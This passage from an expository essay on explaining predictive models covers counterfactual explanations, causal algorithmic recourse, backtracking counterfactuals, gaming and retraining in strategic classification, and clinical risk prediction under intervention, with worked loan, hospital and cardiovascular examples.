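Karimi denies that his argument is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, which researchers rarely have but can still aim for. The comparison is reasonable for defining a goal. But researchers can use test data to tell which of two classifiers is closer to the ideal, whereas they can't tell from records alone which of two causal models is closer to the truth, as the example of the two discount businesses shows. Karimi acknowledges that several causal graphs can fit the same data and recommends working with approximate models. He also accepts that correlational explanations may be enough for detecting patterns,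 biases or anomalies.

Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal SHAP implies a narrower view, that explaining a program requires knowing only that its inputs cause its output. Karimi's scheme is compatible with this view because it uses a causal model of the program to answer questions about how the program works. But in his proof for those questions, he warns that a hidden variable might affect both the inputs and the output. That can happen with a real outcome such as renewal, but not with f(x), which depends only on the values entered.

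Heskes and colleagues object that marginal SHAP ignores root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other features. In the tutoring chain, marginal SHAP does give tutoring a value of zero. That value is correct for someone checking which entries the program uses, but it would mislead a parent who wants to know whether tutoring would raise the predicted score.

Karimi's argument is strongest when a rejected applicant asks how to get a loan. By the time she finished a degree, she would be older and might earn a higher salary, so a record that changes only her education does not describe the application she would later submit.

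## Do counterfactual explanations tell a person what to change?

A lender can explain a rejection without revealing how its model works, by naming a small change to the applicant's record that would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions this way. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different decision in future.

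### Searching for the nearest record

A what-if run starts with an edit and gives a prediction. Wachter and colleagues start with the prediction they want and search for the edit. Given a record x, a model f and a desired prediction y′, they look for the record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term penalises records that miss the desired prediction, and d measures how far x′ is from x. They repeat the search with larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Their suggested distance is

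d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, meaning the median distance between the cases' values of feature k and that feature's own median. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, and not their squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance can change the answer completely. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, the answers were:

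| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| squared differences, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, one point of GPA counts as much as one point on the exam, although GPAs vary far less. The search therefore produced a GPA of 8.4, above the usual maximum of about 4.

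For the black students in the examples, the search also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a smaller change to something else may have been enough to change the prediction. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), most research has considered only this type of explanation, which gives the closest input with a different outcome.

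### A statement about the model

A counterfactual explanation is correct if the model gives the stated prediction for the edited record, which the lender can check with one what-if run. Wachter and colleagues hold other features constant and acknowledge that they use no causal model. They defend this partly by pointing to errors in the data. If the lender recorded an applicant's income as £30,000 when it was £45,000, correcting that entry would change nothing else in her record. A what-if run is the right calculation in that case, so the method suits people who want to contest a decision. It is less suitable for someone who plans to earn more, because a real rise in income may change other features too.

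Researchers in causal inference also use the word "counterfactual", but Shmueli and colleagues show that they usually choose a treatment and estimate the outcome, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome and searches for inputs. A causal estimate comes with a standard error and checks on its assumptions, while researchers judge a counterfactual explanation by how close it is to the original record, how few features it changes, whether the changes are realistic, and whether it still holds when the model changes.

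An explanation can do well on all of these criteria and still be bad advice. In the discount-only model, the predicted chance of renewal is 0.48 with a discount and 0.62 without one. Suppose the company classifies customers above 0.5 as likely to renew. For a customer with a discount, the counterfactual explanation is that the model would have classified her as likely to renew if she had no discount. This explanation changes only one entry, describes something the company could easily do, and would be the same for any accurate model of these data. But taking away her discount would make her less likely to renew.

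Shmueli and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations, but also suggest that they can help answer how different content would have changed the sales from an advertisement. That is a causal question, so a fitted classifier can answer it only under the conditions for back-door adjustment or equally strong ones.

People tend to read counterfactual explanations causally. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) told participants about Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and an AI system that predicted he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactual explanations, including one that said the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants then rated whether they would recommend various changes to Tom to raise his salary. The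 explanations made people more likely to treat the features they mentioned as causes. In a second experiment, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, reduced this effect. The size of the effect in real decisions is unknown, because the researchers invented the explanations and advising a fictional person is easier than acting on the advice.

### Features and actions

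Even if the features affect the decision as a person expects, she can't change them one at a time. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that her income is too low might take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero. If she waits for a raise instead, both features increase.

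Suppose the lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and eight points for each year in the current job, and approves applicants with at least 80 points. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in her job for three years has 74 points. One counterfactual explanation might be that she would have been approved with an income of $56,000.

- If she moves to a job that pays $60,000, she has 60 points and the lender rejects her again.
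- If she stays for six months and gets a raise of $2,000, she has 52 + 28 = 80 points and the lender approves her.

The explanation didn't mention length of employment, so she had no reason to think that changing jobs would hurt her application.

Barocas and colleagues also object to scaling features by their spread in the training data. Under this scaling, one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year of employment, while a competitor with different data might treat $10,000 as equivalent to a year. The applicant above needs either $6,000 more income or nine more months in her job. On the first lender's scale, $6,000 equals 1.2 years, so the nearest change is to wait nine months (0.75 years). On the competitor's scale, $6,000 equals only 0.6 years, so the nearest change is to earn more. The two lenders could give her different advice even if they used the same approval rule,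 and neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

The model may also change while she follows the advice, since lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that lenders treat an explanation as a promise and honour it whatever the new model predicts. Predictions also may not improve steadily in the suggested direction. A model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant could overshoot. Finally, a change that would get her a loan at a high interest rate may not get her one at a rate she would accept.

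A lender could give better advice if it knew more about each applicant, such as whether she is ill, has a new baby or plans to return to college. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to give her more control over her life. Several explanations would let her choose for herself, but offering enough of them eventually reveals the lender's model.

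### Recourse through interventions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest record. They represent an action as an intervention in a structural causal model, so the other features can change in response before the lender's model makes a new prediction.

In the main example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches $200,000. To qualify by changing just one of these, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. Karimi and colleagues mention both as nearest counterfactuals, and their search program returns the one with higher savings.

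But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so that

savings := 0.3 × salary + U,

where U covers everything else that affects savings. We can find out what a salary of $85,000 would do for her in three steps:

1. Abduction: 30% of her present salary is $22,500 and she has $25,000, so her U is $2,500.
2. Action: set her salary to $85,000.
3. Prediction: her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

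A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, but the explanation that gave the $100,000 figure included only the first dollar. The example leaves out the time her savings would take to grow.

Besides recommending too large a change, a counterfactual explanation can recommend an action whose other effects cancel out its benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team whose model suggests planting rice at a higher altitude. If the temperature falls by 1 °C for every 100 metres of altitude, the move may not improve the predicted yield. They prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation generally produces the record it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. The advice to have savings of $30,000 meets this condition because savings don't affect salary.

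Karimi and colleagues calculate that saving another $5,000 is about twice as hard for the applicant as raising her salary by $10,000. Their measure of difficulty, which they call cost, divides each change by the feature's range in the data, so Barocas and colleagues' objection to scaling applies here too. Someone who could borrow $5,000 from her family, another of Karimi and colleagues' examples, would probably find that easier than getting a large raise.

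Another test of the method used German credit data, with an assumed causal graph and equations fitted by linear regression. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual made him six years older. The causal method suggested waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 rejected applicants, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following the causal method when the lender used logistic regression, and 65% more when it used a decision tree.

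A causal graph can also distinguish features that nobody can change, such as race, from features that a person can change only indirectly. An applicant can't set her credit score, for example, but it may rise if she saves more. Changing jobs is still a problem for the method because this one action affects both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions for later work.

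### When the equations are unknown

A lender may be able to draw a reasonable causal graph but is unlikely to know the equation for savings. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, study this situation, assuming that the graph is correct and has no hidden confounders. They prove that if an action affects other features, in general no amount or type of data can guarantee that the action will work. The proof relies on the problem from the discount example, that two models can give the same predictions for all possible data and still give different predictions for one person.

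We can construct such a pair from the salary example. Suppose that U is normally distributed around zero and that savings are 0.3 × salary + U for salaries below $80,000 and 0.3 × salary − U otherwise. The distribution of savings at each salary is the same as before, so we couldn't detect the difference from records or a randomised experiment. But the applicant, whose U is $2,500, would now have only $23,000 in savings at a salary of $85,000. Her total would still be $200,000, so the lender would reject her again.

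Since a guarantee is impossible, Karimi and colleagues look for actions that will probably work. They propose two methods:

- The individual method assumes that each equation consists of an unknown function plus normally distributed noise. It uses Gaussian processes, which average over many functions that fit the data, to estimate a range of possible results for this applicant.
- The group method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result among people who share the features that the action can't affect.

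Both methods require the expected prediction to exceed the approval threshold by a safety margin, which is larger when the result is more uncertain.

In the salary example, nothing comes before salary in the graph, so the group is everyone. The group method therefore does not use the fact that this applicant saves $2,500 more than average. If U has a standard deviation of $2,500, as in the earlier paper's simulation, the chance of approval is 50% at a salary of $90,000 and about 98% at $100,000. These percentages are correct for the group under either version of the savings equation. But if the original equation is right, she needs a raise of only $10,000, and the group method may lead her to aim for a much bigger one.

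Karimi and colleagues compared the methods on simulated loan applications with seven features. The table shows how often the recommended change led to approval under the true equations, and the average size of that change when the lender used logistic regression, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| How the method handles the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Cost |
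|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fits straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Fits flexible curves | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Individual method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Group method | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The methods that fit one set of lines or curves treat their estimates as exact. With logistic regression, they recommended changes nearly as large as the correct ones, but these usually failed, probably because many fell just short of the threshold. The safety margin in the other two methods made their recommendations more reliable but also required larger changes.

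The individual method's perfect score comes from 100 runs in a simulated world, so it doesn't contradict the proof. The method assumes that noise is simply added. In a smaller simulation that violated this assumption, the individual method succeeded 95% of the time and the group method 100%. All these figures count approvals by the lender's model, and they don't measure whether the successful applicants would repay their loans.

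### Plausible records and backtracking

A nearest counterfactual can describe someone who could not exist, like the student with a GPA of 8.4. Many methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, such as accepting only records that resemble many real cases. This constraint doesn't ensure that the person can make the change. Many people may resemble an applicant but have a higher credit score, and she still can't change her score directly.

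*Backtracking Counterfactuals*, by von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), offers a causal way to keep counterfactuals close to realistic cases. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions (the noise terms), rather than overriding one equation as an intervention does.

Their example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. What if the first rifleman had not shot? If we intervene on him alone, the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, we reason that the riflemen always obey the captain and the captain always obeys the court, so the court must not have ordered the execution and the prisoner is alive.

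For the loan applicant, the backtracking question is what would have been different about her if the lender had approved her. Her salary, her U, or both might have been higher. Many combinations are possible, so we need a measure of which are closest to the facts. If we minimise the sum of the squared changes in dollars, her salary would have been $2,000 higher and her U $4,000 higher, giving a salary of $77,000 and savings of $29,600. If we first divide each change by how much that quantity varies in Karimi and colleagues' simulation, her salary would have been about $84,800 and her savings about $28,000. Both answers satisfy the savings equation and reach $225,000, and we can't tell from the records which measure is right.

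Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend interventions for recourse and consider backtracking promising for people who want to understand or contest a decision. Backtracking requires less causal knowledge because it needs only the relation between the background conditions and the features. For example, if X and Y are always equal, the backtracking counterfactuals are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or both copy a common cause. The counterfactuals are therefore easier to estimate, but someone deciding whether to change X needs to know which case is true.

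*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) combines several of these approaches in a method called BRACE. One setting of its objective gives ordinary counterfactual explanations, others give backtracking explanations, and under a further mathematical assumption the method also gives causal recourse. The paper's claim that its explanations are more intuitive for users is based on simulations, but testing it would require a study of users.

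In a full backtracking counterfactual, any background condition may change, including ones that determine a person's age or place of birth. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, let the analyst choose which conditions may change, while the rest keep their actual values. In the loan example, if only the conditions behind her salary may change, the answer is a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000, the same as for the intervention on salary. If only U may change, her salary stays at $75,000 and her savings have to be $30,000. If none of the conditions allowed to change influences the decision, there is no answer.

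De Aguas and Jullum present their method mainly as a way to diagnose why a decision came out as it did. To use the result as recourse, one also has to show that the person can make the change and that it would have the intended effect.

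## Does following the advice change the outcome or only the prediction?

An applicant who follows the advice of causal recourse can win approval from a lender's model, as predicted, without becoming more able to repay, because the model may rely on features that are effects of the outcome or merely accompany it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) therefore distinguishes acceptance, which reverses the model's decision, from improvement, which reverses the real-world state that the model predicts.

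### Treating a symptom

In their example, a hospital admits visitors if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. The causal graph is Vaccination → Infection → Symptoms. Half of the visitors have had the vaccine. In this invented population, 9% of vaccinated visitors and 91% of the others have an infection, and symptoms occur in 95% of infected people and 5% of healthy ones. Among 2,000 visitors, the expected numbers are:

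| Vaccinated | Symptoms | Visitors | Chance of being free of Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 869 | 99.5% |
| yes | yes | 131 | 35% |
| no | no | 131 | 65% |
| no | yes | 869 | 0.5% |

A perfect model with a threshold of 50% admits everyone without symptoms and rejects the 1,000 people who have them, 950 of whom are infected.

Suppose an unvaccinated visitor takes cough drops to hide her symptoms. Symptoms don't affect vaccination, so an ordinary what-if run and causal recourse both correctly show that her predicted chance of being healthy will rise from 0.5% to 65%. The hospital lets her in, but her actual chance is still 0.5%. If all 1,000 rejected visitors do the same, the model's accuracy for this group falls from 95% to 5%. König and colleagues treat vaccination as five times as much effort as taking cough drops, so any method that looks for the easiest way to get accepted recommends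 the cough drops.

### Aiming for improvement

Improvement-focused causal recourse looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ,

where x is the person's present record and γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.95. Causal recourse has a similar condition with the model's decision in place of Y. Since only causes of Y can change Y, the new method never recommends acting on a symptom.

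Like causal recourse, the method has a group version and an individual version. The individual version here requires the full structural causal model. For vaccination, the group version gives a 91% chance of being healthy. The individual version gives our visitor a 99.5% chance, because her symptoms suggest that she isn't among the 9% of people whom the vaccine fails to protect. By a quirk of the equations, those are the same people who stay healthy without it.

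Improvement also brings a guarantee about acceptance. Suppose the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement, p, and the model accepts scores above t. Accepted people have scores of at most 1 and the others have scores of at most t. If η is the share accepted, then p ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives

η ≥ (p − t) / (1 − t).

With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get accepted. For vaccination in the group version, the formula guarantees at least 82%, and the true figure is 87%.

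Acting on the causes of Y doesn't change the relation between the features and Y, so an optimal ordinary model meets the condition on average scores in the group version if there are no hidden confounders and the new records resemble its training data. The individual version needs a special predictor that also uses the person's earlier record.

König and colleagues tested the methods in four simulations, using the correct causal model. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and statistics from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The table shows the results for the individual versions with a confidence target of 95%.

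| Advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by a retrained model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |

The advice from the first two methods was to tune a GitHub profile, while the advice from the third was to get a degree or more experience. Following the third method's advice took about 100 times as much effort as following causal recourse, though that ratio depends on the effort scores the researchers chose for each change. In another simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game the model by changing features that had no effect on it. Causal recourse then led to improvement in about half of cases, because it aimed only to get the predicted probability past 50%.

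The retrained models used the same data as the originals. The paper concludes that acceptance-focused advice is unlikely to still lead to acceptance after such retraining. This overstates the paper's results, in which between 60% and 100% of those who followed the advice were still accepted.

### When many people follow the advice

Retraining does more damage when the new data include people who followed the advice. Suppose the hospital retrains its model on the 2,000 first visits and the 1,000 return visits by people who took cough drops. The data then contain 1,000 unvaccinated people without symptoms, of whom only 9% are healthy. The new model rejects them all, so cough drops lead to acceptance only for the 131 people who already had the vaccine.

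In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice performatively valid if anyone the original model would accept after following it would also be accepted by the best refitted model, whatever the mixture of old and new data. This is guaranteed if, once we know a person's new record, knowing that she acted on advice doesn't help us predict her outcome. Advice to take cough drops doesn't meet this condition, because a person who hid her symptoms is much more likely to be infected than one who never had any.

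There is a proof that, without hidden confounders, advice can become invalid in only two ways. Following the advice may change an effect of the outcome, as cough drops ease the cough that an illness causes, or an effect of the outcome may influence who gets the advice. The second problem can arise even when the advice concerns a real cause of the outcome.

In one example, half of job applicants have a degree. Of those with a degree, 55% are qualified, compared with 45% of those without. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified applicants are. The model therefore rejects exactly the unqualified applicants without a degree. If they all follow the advice to earn one, 10 in every 55 become qualified, or 18%. Suppose the employer then refits the model on 800 first applications and 200 from people who took the advice. Of the 600 applicants with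 a degree, 220 + 36 = 256 are qualified. That is 43%, so the new model rejects all of them, including those who had a degree from the start. An improvement-focused method that required a 95% chance of becoming qualified would not have recommended the degree, because it gives these applicants only an 18% chance.

Advice that leaves effects of the outcome alone stays valid under either of two conditions:

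- The unobserved causes take new, independent values each time a person applies.
- The unobserved causes stay the same, and the old and new records reveal the same information about them. This holds, for example, if the equations are linear with added noise.

König and colleagues fitted a linear causal model to real records of college students' grades and simulated applicants who followed the advice. After refitting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse but didn't change for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so the test shows how badly gaming can fail but doesn't measure how often ordinary advice would lead to gaming.

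The assumption about unobserved causes matters in practice because some of those causes may change over time. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes it. Her ability is probably the same the second time, but her sleep and stress may not be. The paper proposes learning from "recourse data", which record the same people before and after they act, and provides a test that can reject one common way of modelling how the two results are related.

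Advice can also fail even if the model never changes. If a university has 100 places and 50 rejected applicants raise their scores above the old cut-off, the cut-off has to rise. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing both who receives advice and what score to recommend. In experiments on synthetic and real datasets, giving people individual targets could make the advice succeed more often, but following it took more effort.

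In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) design the model and the advice together, looking for a model that retraining would leave unchanged. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, the model settled within a few rounds of retraining. On simulated loan data, it did not settle when applicants responded strongly. The method needs a known causal graph. In the Taiwanese test, the outcomes were scores from a logistic regression and the clients' responses were simulated, so the test can't show whether following the advice would make real borrowers more reliable.

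### Why recourse can cause more mistakes

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that recourse can make a model less accurate even if everyone who follows the advice really improves. This happens because the nearest acceptable record lies on the model's decision boundary, where a good model's predictions are least certain.

Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying a loan. Rejecting them all is a mistake in about 10 cases. If following the advice raises each applicant's actual chance of repaying to the 50% decision boundary, accepting them all is a mistake in about 50 cases. If it changes only their records, their chance of repaying stays at 10%, and accepting them all is a mistake in about 90 cases.

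Fokkema and colleagues prove that if some rejected people follow the advice, the error rate of the best possible classifier rises whether or not those people truly improve. In an example with two normally distributed groups, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% if they improve and to 50% if they don't.

Some people may still be better off. In the loan example, the number of people able to repay rises from 10 to 50, but the error rate counts rejecting someone who can't repay as a success. The result also depends on the advice taking applicants only as far as the decision boundary. If the same applicants reached a 95% chance of repaying, accepting them would be a mistake in only 5 cases.

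Fokkema and colleagues also ran tests on real datasets, using a separate model to estimate the chance of a good outcome for people with the new records. On census data, with Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression and from 16% to 38% for one neural network, but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees. The error rate also rose in most results on home equity loans, while results on a third dataset varied too much to support a conclusion.

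A lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise its standards in advance. If it used to approve applicants with at least 80 points and expects anyone within 10 points of the threshold to close the gap, it can require 90. The same people still get loans, but those who started with 80 to 89 points must do extra work. The lender makes fewer mistakes if that work makes them more likely to repay, but nobody gains if it only changes their records.

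### Rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

A lender or employer could change the classifier instead of the advice, designing it to make improvement more attractive than gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) that this can't be done reliably without causal inference. Suppose an employer rewards contributions to open-source software. The reward encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages gaming if better programmers simply contribute more, and the same records could arise either way.

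They define the improvement that a classifier produces as the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average outcome before. They then imagine a solver that takes any set of data and costs and either returns a classifier with positive improvement or reports that none exists. Given a causal graph whose arrows have lost their heads, the solver could restore them:

1. Pick a line between two variables, A and B.
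2. Treat B as the outcome, and make every action prohibitively expensive except changing A.
3. Ask the solver for a classifier that improves B.
4. If it returns one, the arrow runs from A to B. If it reports failure, the arrow runs from B to A, because changing an effect can't improve its cause.

One request for each line in the graph is enough to recover the whole graph, including the direction of every arrow. Observational data alone generally can't determine these directions, so the solver must have obtained causal information from another source. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the effect on average.

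Good incentives are still possible, because an employer can run experiments. But an employer with one successful classifier doesn't necessarily know the whole causal graph, because the reduction needs a separate answer for every arrow.

Using only causal features isn't strictly necessary either. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, but students still have a reason to learn if studying is easier than cheating. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which changing a cause and an effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone.

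*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that some classifier that uses only causes will make no mistakes after applicants respond, provided that hidden factors make the outcome uncertain only within a limited range and applicants have the resources to move beyond that range. This classifier sets a demanding standard that people can meet only by improving. Applicants who would have gamed an easier model lose at first but may gain in the long run. The supporting experiments use synthetic data.

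*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models populations of users and institutions. In the model, recourse from strict institutions can lead unqualified users to improve, but they start faking again as institutions relax their standards.

### What the applicant wants

Someone who needs a loan may reasonably care about getting it and not about how accurate the lender's predictions are. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites a philosophical account that defines recourse as a dependable ability to reverse unfavourable decisions. An applicant who can get a loan only by spending years on a degree has less of that ability than one who can get it by tidying up her record.

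Gaming can also correct a mistake. Of the 1,000 visitors the hospital rejected for their symptoms, 50 were healthy. For them, cough drops led to the right decision, and requiring vaccination would have been unnecessary. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. They also recommend separate explanations for people who want to contest a decision, such as one showing that a prediction depended on their country of origin. Miller and colleagues cite the view that people's control over a decision rule can be legitimate whether or not it counts as gaming.

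Advice that makes an applicant more likely to repay is better partly for her own sake, because a loan that she can't repay may leave her worse off than a rejection. Advice that only changes her record may also stop working before she reapplies, unless the lender promises to honour it, which would commit the lender to decisions that it knows are wrong. A real improvement will usually still count in her favour after the model is retrained, provided the model is accurate. These reasons matter less for someone who was creditworthy all along, or who can reapply tomorrow at almost no cost.

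## What can these tools be used for, and what does a causal claim need?

A creditworthy person who is rejected for a loan may want to contest the decision instead of changing anything about herself. She needs to know how the lender's program treated her record, and a what-if simulation can show this without a causal model of her finances. Developers and auditors also have questions that are only about the program.

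### Explaining a decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set out what a person may demand to know when refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment. A mobile telephone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of such an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

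The Court held that EU data protection law gives her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

A what-if run provides this. The "result" is her credit assessment, and the main purpose of the right is to let her give her view of the decision and contest it. Suppose the firm reports that a different address would have raised her score enough for a contract. That statement is true if the program gives a high enough score when only the address in her record is changed, whether or not moving house makes anyone more likely to pay a telephone bill. She could use it to object to the use of her address, but not as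 advice to move. A SHAP value would be a less direct answer, because it can be zero even if changing the feature would reverse the decision.

### Finding faults and suggesting hypotheses

What-if runs can also show that a model is unsafe for a particular use. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, refitted a model of five-year cardiovascular risk to the records of 453,451 patients in New Zealand. For patients with untreated high blood pressure, they changed the medication entry from "no" to "yes". The predicted risk rose by 41% on average, although published research indicates that the drugs lower the risk by 27%. The model probably treats a prescription as a sign of past high blood pressure. This helps it forecast risk, but a doctor who used its predictions to choose treatments would withhold useful drugs. The run didn't need a causal graph, but recognising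 the fault required outside knowledge of what the drugs do.

An auditor can test a protected feature in the same way, as Wachter and colleagues did when they found that their network used race. If changing the entry for sex makes no difference, that is weaker evidence, because other features may reveal a person's sex, as they did for Frye and colleagues' network. So the auditor must also compare the predictions and errors for actual men and women.

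SHAP can help find some kinds of data leakage, where a model learns from information it will not have when it is used. If a model of cancellations includes a field that staff fill in only after a customer leaves, that field will probably have very large SHAP values, and someone who knows how the company keeps its records can spot the mistake. SHAP is less useful if test cases have influenced training, because no single column is at fault. Bracher-Smith and Escott-Price (2025), in *Decoding the genomic symphony*, report that genetic models of Alzheimer's disease have reached AUCs as high as 0.97, although the maximum should be about 0.82 under common assumptions about heritability and prevalence. They suspect flaws such as exposure to test data, based on that ceiling and on reviews of how researchers built the models, not on feature attributions.

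SHAP rankings can also suggest what to study next. *Time-updated explainable machine learning predicts short-term mortality in peritoneal dialysis patients* lists C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), albumin and haemoglobin among the top modifiable predictors of death. These are reasonable candidates for a trial, but the paper already calls them "actionable intervention targets", and low albumin may be a sign of severe illness rather than a cause of death. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* words its claims better, describing its simulated changes in diet, sleep and weight as "model-based input modification analyses".

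### Why moving the slider misleads

A doctor may enter a patient's details into a risk calculator, then move the blood-pressure slider to show what treatment would achieve. Lin and colleagues believe this practice is widespread. They compared it with published estimates of each treatment's effect and with inverse probability weighting of the New Zealand records. Weighting gives more influence to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them, which makes the treated and untreated groups more alike. The table gives the risk after each change as a multiple of the risk before it.

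| Change | Slider | Weighted records | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lower blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Start blood-pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lower cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Start cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

In the two drug rows, the slider method also set the patient's blood pressure or cholesterol to a healthy level, which is why the figure for blood-pressure drugs is 1.12 and not 1.41.

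The slider's estimate was close to the published effect for cholesterol and not far off for smoking, but a doctor couldn't tell from the calculator that these estimates are better than the one for blood-pressure drugs. Weighting is a proper causal method, but it also made those drugs look harmful, which Lin and colleagues attribute to confounders missing from the records. Its estimates were imprecise too, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.62 for these drugs. The published effects are also uncertain, since trial patients may differ from those in ordinary practice.

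The predicted risk without treatment can also be too low. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* points out that deciding whether to start treatment requires knowing the patient's risk if they remain untreated. But some patients who are untreated when their records begin start treatment later, which lowers the risk that the model learns for people like them.

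### Models built to predict risk under treatment

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built several models of ten-year cardiovascular risk from the records of four million people in the UK. Their example is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model predicts a risk of 15.32% for her without blood-pressure drugs and 17.68% with them.

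The simplest fix is to set the model's coefficient for the drugs to a causal estimate from earlier research and fit the rest as usual. The model then estimates Jane's risk at 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. If she starts taking them and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the estimate falls to 11.05%, even though the 12.79% already assumed she would take them. The drug coefficient includes the part of the drugs' effect that passes through blood pressure, so entering her lower blood pressure counts that part twice. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by always entering her blood pressure from before treatment. The estimates are then 17.54% without the drugs and 13.01% with them at both visits.

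That model handles only the drugs. To cover diet, exercise and other treatments as well, Sperrin and colleagues combine two components. An ordinary predictive model estimates Jane's risk if she changes nothing, which is 16.88%. A causal model then adjusts this figure for changes in her blood pressure, cholesterol and weight. It assumes that each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the hazard (the rate at which people develop the disease) by 1.025. Lowering her pressure by 20 points therefore multiplies her hazard by 1/1.025²⁰ = 0.61, and her risk becomes

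1 − (1 − 0.1688)^0.61 = 10.7%.

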